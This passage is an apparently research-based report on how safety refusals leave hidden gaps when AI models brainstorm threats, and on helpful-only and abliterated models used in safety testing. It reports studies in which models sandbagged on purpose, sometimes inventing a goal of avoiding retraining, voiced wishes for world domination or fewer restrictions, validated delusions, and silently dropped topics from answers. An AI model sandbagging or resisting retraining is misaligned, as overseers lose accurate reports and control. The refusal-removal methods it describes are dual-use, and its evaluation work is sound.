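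Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, compared DeepSeek-R1's answers with the reasoning it displays before them. They asked it to comment on 646 topics that had been censored in China. It openly blocked 12 of them (1.9 per cent) with an error message or an empty reply. For another 72 (about 11 per cent), the reasoning contained keywords from the topic but the answer contained none. Neither happened with 20 comparison topics unrelated to China. This method detects answers that avoid their subject, but it would miss the subtler omissions that matter most in brainstorming, such as one missing item in a list of twenty. Still, the result shows that a model can mention a topic in its reasoning but not in its answer, and that this can happen far more often than open refusal.

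Changes in training may make gaps in a model's answers harder to see. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, proposes training a model to be as helpful as the safety policy allows, based on the safety of its output rather than on whether the prompt should be refused. The paper reports safer answers to requests that could serve good or bad purposes. The analyst may well get more from such a model than from one that refuses outright. But if the answer doesn't mention what was left out, she gets a partial list instead of a refusal she could have acted on.

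### Why asking again doesn't reveal a suppressed class

If the model always suppresses a class, cᵢ is zero. That makes pᵢcᵢ zero, so the chance of seeing the class is zero for any number of requests.

The analyst also cannot rely on the fact that new ideas have stopped appearing. In the invented example, 50 requests produce about 38 pathways. The three classes other than medical devices will usually all appear within the first 20 requests, and about four times in five the remaining 30 requests will add no new class. She may reasonably conclude that the model has run out of ideas, but she has learned only that it has run out of the kinds it readily lets through.

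If fifty requests produce no pathway from a given class, she can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that pᵢcᵢ is below about 6 per cent, but she can't tell which of the two factors is small.

Asking a different question is more useful than repeating the same one. If the analyst asks specifically how somebody could interfere with medical devices, the model may refuse, which would reveal a gap she couldn't see before. But it could instead give a degraded answer, and she can only ask the question if she has already thought of medical devices.

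### What comparisons of generated harms have found

The closest thing to a test of this skew is a January 2024 study in which Allaham and Diakopoulos compared the kinds of harm that different models proposed for AI technologies. They collected 91,930 news articles about AI from 266 outlets in 30 countries, of which 17,590 mentioned negative impacts. They then used a language model to turn each of these into a neutral description of the technology and a summary of its reported harms.

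The researchers then had four models each generate one negative impact for each of 514 of the descriptions. They prompted GPT-4 and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which their developers had trained to follow instructions. They trained GPT-3 and the base version of Mistral-7B on descriptions and harms from the rest of the news collection. They sorted the generated impacts into ten categories, seven of which appear here.

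| Category | News articles | GPT-4 | Mistral-7B-Instruct | GPT-3, trained on news | Mistral-7B, trained on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal impacts | 42.0% | 26.7% | 25.3% | 36.0% | 41.8% |
| Privacy | 16.5% | 23.7% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 9.9% |
| Economic impacts | 9.9% | 24.5% | 33.5% | 8.9% | 13.9% |
| AI governance | 7.2% | 0.8% | 0% | 9.1% | 6.4% |
| Physical and digital harms | 5.3% | 7.8% | 4.7% | 4.1% | 7.1% |
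| AI-generated content | 1.9% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Autonomous system safety | 1.2% | 0% | 0.8% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

GPT-4 produced nothing in two categories, AI-generated content and the safety of autonomous systems such as self-driving cars. Mistral-7B-Instruct also missed two. The models trained on news covered all ten categories, though 9 to 15 per cent of their outputs were not negative impacts.

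Allaham and Diakopoulos also calculated each model's Gini coefficient, a measure of concentration that is zero when all categories are equally common. The coefficient was 0.55 for GPT-4 and 0.58 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, compared with 0.44 and 0.50 for the models trained on news and 0.51 for the news itself. The instruction-trained models concentrated somewhat more on a few categories, but the differences are small.

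Open refusals can't explain GPT-4's missing categories, because all 514 of its outputs were valid negative impacts. GPT-4 could have silently avoided some subjects, but this is unlikely. It mentioned physical and digital harms, a category that includes warfare and threats to human life, more often than the news did. A model that avoided dangerous subjects would probably avoid warfare and threats to human life before it avoided car crashes.

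The study's design offers simpler explanations. The two models with full coverage were trained on the same body of news that supplied the categories, which gave them an advantage. Each model could also give only one harm per technology. If GPT-4 ranks job loss above crashes for a self-driving car, its answer will omit crashes, though a list of five harms might have included them.

A follow-up by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies*, again found that Mistral-7B trained on news covered categories where GPT-4 had gaps. It used the same approach and the same number of outlets and countries, so it adds little independent support.

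More recent work also points to causes other than refusal. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) cites research in which language models increased the number of ideas but often made them less varied. Asked for AI risks, models tend to raise general concerns such as privacy or bias and overlook those specific to a field. GPT-4's results fit this pattern fairly well, since it overproduced privacy and economic harms. In the formula, pᵢ is uneven even before any refusal takes effect. Removing refusals would not fix that, and helpful-only models have their own biases.

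To separate the two causes, researchers would need to compare lists from a safety-trained model and a helpful-only version of the same model. No such comparison appears to have been published. The skew is therefore a reasonable inference from good evidence that refusal rates differ between classes, but nobody has measured it in actual brainstorming.

A developer with both versions could run this experiment without much difficulty. It could send each version the same request for a single pathway 200 times, then have people sort the answers into classes without knowing which version produced them. The ratio of the two counts for a class estimates cᵢ. With the invented numbers, the helpful-only version would propose about 20 pathways involving medical devices and the safety-trained version about one, a difference large enough to detect. The estimate would be less reliable if helpful-only training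 had also changed which pathways the model tends to generate for reasons unrelated to refusals.

### Checks an evaluator can run

Most evaluators can't run that experiment, but they can look for signs of skew.

The easiest check is to log every refusal as a gap in coverage. The analyst asks about each area separately and records the area, the model, the date and what happened. If the model refuses, she marks the area "not examined" rather than "no threats found". Noting where the refusal came from also helps, as Noels and colleagues did. They assumed that error messages and identical stock replies came from a filter, while refusals in varied wording came from the model itself. Only the model's own refusals are likely to change on a second attempt.

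Searching for stock phrases is becoming a less reliable way to find refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 72 per cent of 144 unexplained refusals by GPT-4o were identical, while newer models vary their wording and give reasons. The paper also provides a small example of good logging. Claude Opus 4.8, used to label other models' answers, returned five refusals instead of labels, and the paper reports them by subject: three concerned abuse of a tool for running code, one indiscriminate weapons and one violent crime. Nobody seems to have published a threat model with a log of this kind.

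Another check is to compare the model's list with known incidents. The analyst collects real attacks on hospitals, leaves them out of the prompt and counts how many match a pathway on the list. She can then ask the model about the missing ones by name. If it can describe an incident but never proposed anything like it, lack of knowledge doesn't explain the omission. If the list misses severe incidents more often than others, that would suggest suppression, although the model might rarely propose such attacks even without refusal training.

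*LITMUS* (2026) comes close to this check. It describes a system that breaks a proposed use of a language model into small tasks, pairs each with possible risks and searches the scientific literature for evidence. The system's results agreed well with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and with human experts who checked a random sample. The system did less well on poorly documented risks. However, the comparison tested a way of finding evidence and was not designed to detect refusals.

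Some brainstorming tools use past incidents as an input. *RiskLens* (2026) describes Farsight, which finds incident reports similar to the application a developer is working on and helps the developer explore possible harms. These reports can fill gaps, but an analyst can't use an incident to test the model's recall if the model has just read about it, so the analyst should withhold some incidents from the model.

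Incident records are also uneven. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) cites an analysis in which most recorded AI incidents arose from how people interacted with the systems. Incident databases don't include catastrophes that haven't happened yet, so a model could list every known incident and still suppress the worst pathways.

An analyst can also compare models. If one model proposes a class of pathway that another never mentions, she has found a gap in the second list. But models that refuse the same things will leave the same gaps, and Marshall and colleagues found a good deal of overlap. The models that refused most tended to refuse nearly everything the others refused, plus more. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 risky questions, and the best combination of six models answered 388. All 52 models refused the remaining ten, nine of which belonged to the most dangerous tier, so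 comparing models works least well for the most dangerous questions. It is also less useful among leading closed models, four of which together answered only about 60 per cent of the risky questions.

An analyst may learn more by comparing one model with itself over time. When Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July 2026, weeks after the first test, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the risky questions had risen from 45.5 to 73.5 per cent. Almost all its refusals now came from the provider's filter, whereas none had in the first test. GPT-5.5's rate had fallen from 67.2 to 52.3 per cent. If the analyst had saved her lists from both dates, she could look for classes that had disappeared or returned. This would be weaker evidence than a comparison with a helpful-only version, since the provider may have changed other things too, but it needs no special access.

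If the model displays its reasoning, she can also check it for pathways that don't appear in the answer. Qiu and colleagues went further on political topics by having a second model, DeepSeek-V3, write an answer from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and comparing it with R1's original answer. In brainstorming, this method would miss any pathway that never entered the reasoning.

Human experts have to cover the areas that the model refuses to cover. Marshall and colleagues used a similar procedure to write their questions. After the specialists wrote a first set, the team checked which themes and types of biological agent were missing, and the specialists wrote more questions to cover them. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case also found severe pathways through their own brainstorming. This work is much the same as filling gaps left by a model's refusals, although neither group was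 doing that.

The analyst can use the refusal log to decide where to spend the experts' time. If it shows that the model declined to discuss medical devices, she can take that part of the threat model to the hospital's biomedical engineers. To find gaps that the log doesn't show, she can ask the experts to write down their own pathways before they see the model's list. Otherwise, they might read its twenty confidently worded entries and assume the work is already done.

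## Helpful-only models and their defects

If the hospital analyst could use a model that complied with every request, refusals would leave no gaps in her list. Developers build helpful-only models to approximate this, mostly to measure what a model can do. But some of these models still refuse, and training a model to comply can also change how it behaves when nobody has asked for anything harmful.

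### How developers make them

A language model starts as a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Developers then train it to follow instructions and, usually, to refuse harmful ones. They can make a helpful-only model by leaving out the refusal training or by training a finished model to comply with harmful instructions.

A model can learn to refuse even without harmlessness training, because ordinary training data also contains refusals. In *Building Helpful-Only Large Language Models*, Ko, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a small Llama 3.1 base model on public collections of conversations and rated answers. For the first version, they used the data unchanged. The conversations were with ChatGPT and included its refusals, and the model refused 53.0 per cent of the prompts in four public tests of refusal. For the second version, they removed the refusals and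 trained the model to prefer answers to refusals. It refused 15.1 per cent of the prompts and scored about the same as the first version on general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Test prompts | Refused, data unchanged | Refused, helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, harmful | 90.2% | 15.2% |
| SORRY-Bench, harmful | 63.6% | 16.2% |
| XSTest, harmful | 92.0% | 45.5% |
| XSTest, safe but harmful-sounding | 29.2% | 24.4% |
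| OR-Bench, harmful | 76.6% | 13.3% |
| OR-Bench, safe but harmful-sounding | 21.6% | 9.1% |

The helpful-only version still refused nearly half of the harmful prompts in XSTest. It also refused almost as many of the safe ones as the first version did, perhaps because the model could not answer some of them and the grader counted those replies as refusals. However, its pass rates, the cᵢ of the selection formula, were much more even, ranging from about 55 to 91 per cent across the six groups, compared with 8 to 78 per cent for the first version. A list from the helpful-only version should therefore still be skewed, but less so.

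Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI studied how dangerous it could become if someone else removed its refusals (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers rewarded a nearly finished version for complying with unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate on such prompts fell to near zero, and it kept its scores on tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

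They also found that refusals can hide much of what a model is able to do. On one set of long-form biology questions, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer. A version they trained to comply and to be better at biology scored higher than human experts, though some of that gain came from the biology training.

### Why a base model is no simple substitute

A base model has had no refusal training, but it also has not learned to follow instructions reliably, so it is not a helpful-only model. If the analyst asks it for twenty ways to disrupt a hospital, it may repeat her question or continue with something irrelevant.

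Some base models also refuse. Three small ones refused an average of 48 per cent of a set of harmful instructions, compared with 90 per cent for the versions trained for chat. One likely reason is that web text collected since late 2022 includes refusals written by ChatGPT. This can't be the whole explanation, because the first LLaMA model, one of the three, was trained on older text and still refused about half of the instructions. The exact rates are unreliable, since small changes to a prompt can change a base model's answer a lot.

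Teaching a base model to follow instructions doesn't necessarily remove these refusals. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a 2026 study from the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes, trained several base models on harmless mathematics problems. The models learned to follow instructions on other subjects too, but some often refused harmful requests. Training base models to comply with harmful requests often caused more bad behaviour in other areas than giving finished models the same training.

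### Defects in five existing models

The same study tested five existing helpful-only models. Three were Anthropic's helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The others were Jinx, based on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and an "abliterated" version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Abliteration edits a model's weights to suppress the internal direction that controls refusal.

| Defect | Where the researchers found it | What happened |
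|---|---|---|
| Residual refusals | Sonnet 4.5 often, Opus 4.5 to some extent | The model refused requests in StrongREJECT, a test set of harmful prompts |
| Regret | Sonnet 4.5 and Jinx | The model gave a harmful answer, then called it inappropriate when the user asked about it |
| Validation of delusions | Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5, Jinx and abliterated Qwen | The model supported delusions that a user expressed |
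| Poor response to system prompts | Most of the five | The model kept helping with harmful requests after being told to refuse them |
| Sandbagging | Opus 4.5 | The model did badly on purpose at simple arithmetic |
| Broader misalignment | Jinx often, Sonnet 4 and abliterated Qwen to a lesser extent | The model gave harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions |
| Political censorship | Jinx and abliterated Qwen | The model gave one-sided answers in favour of the Chinese Communist Party |

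The models failed to obey system prompts (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) that told them to refuse harmful requests, though they could obey other system prompts. The researchers take this as a sign that training had broken the models' ability to refuse, even though the aim was a model that does whatever its instructions say.

In the sandbagging test, a model receives a goal and then learns that a high arithmetic score would interfere with it. The ordinary Opus 4.5 often recognised the situation as a test and dismissed it. The helpful-only version explicitly put the goal ahead of accuracy and sandbagged much more often. This could be an extreme form of obedience, since the goal came from the system prompt. The other four helpful-only models sandbagged about as much as their ordinary counterparts, or less.

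Jinx showed the worst misalignment. In answering eight open-ended questions, it recommended crimes, expressed a wish for world domination and occasionally invented instructions to ignore human laws. Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers much less often, and these usually expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better.

OpenAI has found something similar in its own models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a second model judged 7 per cent of a helpful-only GPT-4o's answers to be misaligned before any further training. Further training on some harmless data raised the share to as much as three times that level. When OpenAI rewarded o3-mini for giving incorrect information or writing insecure code, the resulting misalignment was strongest in a helpful-only version.

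The political censorship came from Qwen itself, whose training discourages answers on topics the Chinese authorities consider sensitive. With reasoning switched on, the original Qwen3.5 refused 21 per cent of the researchers' questions on these topics and answered another 72.5 per cent from the Chinese Communist Party's point of view. The abliterated version refused none, but 96.5 per cent of its answers were pro-Party, so removing the refusals had mostly replaced them with propaganda. Jinx did better, with 5 per cent refusals and 50 per cent pro-Party answers. None of the helpful-only Claude models exceeded 7 per cent for refusals and pro-Party answers combined.

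The researchers did not know how the five models were trained, so they also trained their own. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models on examples of compliance with harmful requests, then rewarded further compliance. Many of the same defects appeared, and misalignment generally grew with training. When they replaced the harmful examples with an equal amount of harmless data, no egregious misalignment appeared, so extra training alone was not the cause.

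### Training on a description of the character

The researchers attribute these defects to simple compliance training, which teaches a model to stop refusing without giving it a consistent idea of what it is. A model that still describes itself as harmless will comply and then apologise. They therefore wrote a constitution, a document describing how a coherent helpful-only model behaves and why, and trained models on it as well.

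One version of the training added questions and answers about the constitution, and a judge model rewarded replies that followed it. Another version also trained the models on synthetic documents based on the constitution. The documents seem to have had a deeper effect. Without them, Haiku often cited the constitution in its reasoning or wrote that it had no reason to refuse, while the version trained on them hardly ever mentioned the constitution but acted in line with it.

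Both versions complied with harmful requests about as readily as the models with simple compliance training. They were also less misaligned, expressed less regret and were better at following a system prompt that told them to refuse. The Qwen models gave fewer censored answers.

Bad behaviour can survive training by appearing only under certain conditions, so the researchers looked for hidden misalignment. They sent the models harmful prompts, then asked questions designed to reveal power-seeking. In the models trained on documents, misalignment rose slightly but stayed well below the level in other helpful-only models. Informal searches for other triggers found nothing consistent. These results are encouraging, but they can't rule out a trigger that nobody tried.

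Even after the remedy, the models often validated delusions, although the training had included material meant to prevent this. Those trained on documents sandbagged more than either ordinary models or the other helpful-only ones. Even when the researchers had given them no goal, they sometimes invented one, such as avoiding retraining, and then sandbagged. They could also still describe themselves as models trained to be harmless. All the models behaved worse when they answered without reasoning first.

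The researchers also had to specify each behaviour they wanted, such as obeying a system prompt that calls for refusals. A developer using this method will probably fix the defects it anticipates but may miss others.

### What the defects would do to brainstorming

The study did not test harm brainstorming, so the effects described here are inferences from its results.

Residual refusals would leave gaps in a list, as refusals do with an ordinary model. The analyst might be less likely to look for these gaps because she believes the model doesn't refuse, so she should keep her refusal log even with a helpful-only model.

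Regret would cause trouble later in the session. If she asked for twenty pathways and then asked which were the most realistic, the model might disown the list. She could avoid this by asking for the ranking in a new conversation.

A model that agrees uncritically would be worse at sorting ideas. In the hospital example, the analyst cut twenty suggested routes to eight. If she asked a model that validates delusions whether each route would work, it might say yes to all twenty, which would waste her time. It would be worse if she wrongly believed that nobody could reach the backups from outside and the model agreed, because she might then delete a serious pathway. She would do better to ask for the strongest arguments for and against each route without giving her own opinion, or to leave the sorting to people.

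Sandbagging matters most when the subject is AI itself. If an evaluator asks a model how an AI system might evade its overseers, and explains that developers will use the answer to train such behaviour away, the request resembles the situation in which some of the models did badly on purpose. A model that sandbagged here would give a short or weak list, with no refusal to show that it had held anything back. The evaluator could leave out how the answer will be used and also ask a different model.

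The other forms of misalignment would probably damage the list less, since the analyst asked for harmful suggestions. They would do more damage if she then asked for countermeasures, because a model that gives dangerous advice to ordinary users might recommend a bad defence. A model that expresses a wish for fewer restrictions may also assess the seriousness of AI risks poorly.

Inherited censorship could remove actors or motives from a threat model. If the analyst asked a Qwen-based model who might attack the hospital, it might leave out groups linked to the Chinese state or play down their motives. The researchers asked about politically sensitive topics in general, so their finding might not apply to technical questions. But if it did, abliteration would have removed the refusal that could have alerted the analyst to the gap.

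Poor response to system prompts should hardly affect brainstorming, since the models followed other instructions. It would matter more to the analyst's employer. A hospital, for example, could not rely on a system prompt to limit its staff's use of a helpful-only model to work on the hospital's own network.

Agreeableness, sandbagging and misalignment could also distort the comparison proposed earlier between the safety-trained and helpful-only versions of a model.

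### Open-weight models with refusals removed

Developers give few outsiders access to their own helpful-only models, but anyone can download one of the many "uncensored" open-weight models, which have had their refusals removed.

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), the research organisation FAR.AI measured how much removing refusals changes what users can get from open-weight models. It tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models ranging in size from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (weights), first with their refusals intact and again after removing them by further training or, for most models, by abliteration.

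They measured compliance and knowledge separately. For compliance, they asked open-ended questions about biological, chemical and computer attacks, and an automated grader decided whether the model had answered. For knowledge, they used a multiple-choice test of related but mostly harmless facts. They scored the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability, rather than what it wrote, so a refusal could not lower the score.

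On the biology questions, the original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5 per cent of the dangerous requests, although one 70-billion-parameter model complied more often. Removing refusals raised compliance to as much as 95 per cent but hardly changed the models' knowledge. With or without refusals, the share of correct answers ranged from about 55 per cent for the smallest Llama model to about 85 per cent for the largest.

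The researchers estimate a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying its accuracy by its compliance rate. A model with 85 per cent accuracy and 5 per cent compliance scores about 0.04. With 95 per cent compliance, it would score about 0.81. The safety gap is the difference between a model's scores before and after its safeguards are removed, and it grew with model size because larger models are more accurate.

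This helps an analyst who needs a substitute for a developer's helpful-only model, but the result is only a rough estimate, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. A model that does well on harmless multiple-choice questions may do worse on dangerous open-ended ones. The models are also old now, and newer ones may have safeguards that are harder to remove.

Removing refusals can't add knowledge that a model lacks. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss extra biology training and compared it with a helpful-only version of o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time. gpt-oss did slightly better on one of their own biology tests and worse on the rest. An analyst who switches to an open-weight model may get fewer refusals but miss pathways that a stronger model would have identified.

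Downloaded models can also have mundane faults. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026), a draft from July 2026, compares two models with abliterated versions made by the same person. One of the abliterated versions came with an outdated template, the file that arranges a conversation into the format a model expects. The template garbled the system prompt, so Fafuła had to discard that run and repeat it. An analyst who doesn't check for this could blame poor answers on the removal of refusals when a formatting error caused them.

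### The cost in quality and variety

Whether removing refusals makes a model's answers worse depends largely on the method. Dombrowski and colleagues asked their models 100 harmless trivia questions and had another model grade the answers. Abliterated models did about as well as the originals. Models further trained to comply typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower, though larger models lost less. Further training on harmless data also lowered quality, so the loss seems to come at least partly from retraining a finished model on a small set of examples.

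Ko and colleagues found the same kind of loss when they retrained their ordinary Llama model to comply, using a method from earlier research. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 63.2 to 23.4 per cent, whereas the helpful-only version they had built from the base model scored 66.3 per cent. OpenAI retrained a finished model without lowering its benchmark scores, so the loss is avoidable, at least for a developer with OpenAI's resources.

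Removing refusals can also make a model less likely to admit ignorance. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, Ko and colleagues' ordinary model declined to answer 20.0 per cent of the questions, while the helpful-only version declined 2.4 per cent. As they point out, accuracy on the questions attempted did not fall, but it was only 4.6 per cent for the ordinary model and 4.8 per cent for the helpful-only one, so answering more questions mostly meant making more mistakes. By these figures, the share of all questions answered wrongly rose from about 76 to 93 per cent. In brainstorming, a model like this might invent a weakness in a medical device instead of admitting that it doesn't know the product.

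However, the helpful-only version was better at judging harmful material. Ko and colleagues gave the models 196 pairs of answers in which the more helpful answer was also the harmful one, and asked which was more helpful. The helpful-only version was right 69.9 per cent of the time, compared with 30.1 per cent for the ordinary version and 19.4 per cent for GPT-4o. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so the safety-trained models were apparently marking answers down for being harmful. They might make the same mistake if the analyst asked which of two attacks was more practical.

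Abliteration has its own side effects on judgement. Fafuła had the four models predict whether Polish shares would rise or fall, a task that none of them refused. Given the same evidence, the abliterated version of Google's Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often. Both also used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticise their decisions. Gemma's rate fell from 3.7 to 2.7 per hundred words and Qwen's from 3.5 to 1.3. Fafuła chose which words to count only after the run.

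This is a draft by one independent researcher, and it concerns share prices, which are very different from hospital attacks. Optimism is also ambiguous in brainstorming, since a model could be optimistic about the attacker's chances or about the hospital's defences. The loss of doubtful language is easier to apply, because an analyst who uses a model's hedges to decide which pathways to check first would have less information for that decision.

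None of these tests measured how varied a model's ideas are, which matters at least as much for coverage as the quality of each idea. Fafuła's results provide slight evidence about variety. Each prediction also had a time horizon of one, two or four weeks. The original Qwen gave one week about 95 per cent of the time and the abliterated version about 55 per cent, so the abliterated version's answers were more varied in this respect. Gemma gave one week almost every time, with or without its refusals.

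## What developers and government institutes use instead

Despite these defects, developers use helpful-only models for some of their most important safety tests. In other tests, they keep the refusal training and switch off only the safety classifiers, or they test the ordinary model and adjust its score to account for refusals. An analyst who asks these versions for a list of harm pathways could get very different answers, so she needs to know which version she is using.

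### Anthropic's snapshots

Developers publish a system card with each major model to describe how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 covers several snapshots, or versions of the model from different points in training. Some had the usual safety training, and others were helpful-only. Anthropic also tested the version it planned to release. For many of the dangerous-capability tests, Anthropic reports the highest score from any snapshot.

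This rule offers some protection against a defective helpful-only model. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 sometimes deliberately did badly at arithmetic. If it did the same in a capability test, an ordinary snapshot could still set the score. The protection fails on tasks that the ordinary snapshots refuse and the helpful-only model underperforms on.

Anthropic ran what it calls a "lightweight" check for this kind of problem in Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The blogger thezvi quotes the company's description in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic took a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, including some from a helpful-only snapshot, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade each one for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness. A grader like this can detect degraded answers as well as open refusals. However, the sample mixed four snapshots, so an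 overall rate would not show how often the helpful-only one refused.

Later cards describe reduced-safeguard versions in different terms. In its May 2026 summary for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that the model "without safeguards" did somewhat better than its predecessor on most cyber tests. "Without safeguards" could mean a helpful-only model or an ordinary one with its classifiers off. The July card for Claude Opus 5 names the versions used in a test of whether the model could run an online influence campaign by itself. Anthropic found that the helpful-only version was well below the ability required, while the fully trained model refused.

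Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and their card, *Claude Fable 5*, describes them as configurations of one model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cyber security. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, which makes it a form of reduced-safeguard access. It is not necessarily helpful-only, because a developer can lift the blocks in particular fields without training a model to comply with everything.

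### OpenAI's corrected scores and helpful-only tests

OpenAI uses different methods for different levels of danger. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's plan for managing severe risks, a model reaches the High level in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. It reaches the Critical level if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the engineering without human help.

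For the High level, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of a model that still refuses some questions. OpenAI counts each refusal as a correct answer to get an upper bound on the model's ability. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of the total. The table applies both methods to OpenAI's results. OpenAI doesn't report scores with refusals left out, so that column is an estimate, calculated by dividing the first score by the share of questions answered.

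| Biology test | Refusals counted as wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals counted as correct | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Know-how and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

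The correction changes the conclusion in one case, the know-how test. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused or avoided 16. Its raw score was below the threshold, but its score under either correction was above it. However, the upper bound also rises whenever a model refuses more, and a model that refused everything would score 100 per cent. OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some of Astra's corrected scores mostly to its safety training.

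A developer can correct for refusals on a capability test that has a fixed number of questions. Brainstorming has no set number of answers, so if the hospital analyst receives nine pathways, she can't add back the ones the model withheld. A version of the model that doesn't refuse is therefore more valuable for brainstorming than for many capability tests.

OpenAI uses a helpful-only version for the Critical level because it has trained its ordinary models to refuse much of the relevant work. The two versions of Astra scored about the same on two tasks. The helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary one 0.40 at predicting how mutations affect a human protein, where the threshold was 0.60. They scored 0.45 and 0.42 at predicting which animals' cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter, where the threshold was 0.75. The ordinary Astra may have had little reason to refuse these tasks,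 which consist of predicting laboratory measurements, so the similar scores are weak evidence about how the two versions would compare on openly dangerous questions.

OpenAI gave SecureBio an ordinary pre-release version of Astra and one it calls "bio-railfree (helpful-only)". SecureBio ran its capability tests with the production classifiers turned off. Its virology scores came from the ordinary version, which could still refuse, and some of its results on longer tasks came from the helpful-only version.

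To measure refusal training by itself, OpenAI turns off the surrounding safeguards. Tested this way, Astra refused 91.5 to 98.3 per cent of prompts written to defeat earlier models' refusals, depending on the subject. These prompts were determined attempts to get harmful help, so the rate for an honest analyst would probably be lower. Still, the result suggests that Astra would refuse some of the analyst's requests even with its classifiers switched off.

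Turning off the provider's filter might make more difference for other models. When Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026, nearly all its refusals came from the filter. An evaluator who could turn it off would probably get far more answers without needing a helpful-only version, although the model itself might refuse some requests that the filter had been catching first.

### Reporting results before and after mitigation

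*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) surveyed developers' practice as of March 2025 and found that Google had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with its safety measures in place. Google noted that the model refused more often than earlier ones but did not give refusal rates. Gemini 1.5 is an old model, and Google's practice may have changed since.

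The survey found other vague descriptions. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 models without defining the term. Meta tested Llama 3.1 "without guardrails" in some cyber security work, but the model still refused requests. OpenAI's system card for o1 was the most complete, with results for versions before and after mitigation.

Bowen and colleagues argue that companies should report test results for a model both with and without its safety mitigations, because either result alone can mislead. If a safety-trained model refuses every dangerous request, the public still doesn't know what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. Finding that a model without mitigations is incapable doesn't show whether the developer's refusals would work on a later, more capable model.

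They illustrated this with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions to estimate knowledge and 39 openly dangerous questions to test compliance, much as Dombrowski and colleagues did with open-weight models. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70 to 75 per cent on the multiple-choice questions. On the dangerous questions, GPT-4o complied about half the time and o1 complied 10 to 15 per cent of the time. Despite their similar knowledge, GPT-4o needed stronger refusals, while o1 mainly needed protection against theft and attempts to get around its safeguards.

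These conclusions depend on the chosen limit. If 60 per cent is too high a score, both models are a concern, but if 80 per cent is acceptable, neither is dangerous yet.

One objection is that a company needs only one good argument that a model is safe, so it can stop testing once it shows either that the model lacks the ability or that it reliably refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that evaluations should also help people prepare for later models and for safeguards that fail. This seems right for a government deciding what to require, though it makes testing more expensive for the company.

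"Before mitigation" can also be a misleading name. If a developer trains a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, there may be no earlier version that differs only in lacking refusals. Bowen and colleagues point out that the developer then has to build a helpful-only model specially for the test. The gap between the two results therefore includes any side effects of building that model. Astra's helpful-only version did slightly worse than the ordinary one on the protein test, which refusals can't explain.

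The Opus 5 influence test is close to what they proposed, since Anthropic reported results for both versions.

### What the government institutes receive

In March 2025 Bowen and colleagues found that government agencies and other outside evaluators mostly tested models with their safeguards in place. By May 2026 this had changed, at least in the United States. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests advanced models for the US government. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers "frequently" give the center models with reduced or removed safeguards.

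By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The announcement added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The announcement doesn't break the 40 down by type of access, so some may have involved ordinary models. It also doesn't specify which safeguards the developers removed, and "reduced" could mean anything from a relaxed classifier to a helpful-only model. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, which will limit what the public can learn about them.

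The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026). Switching off the classifiers doesn't remove the model's own refusals.

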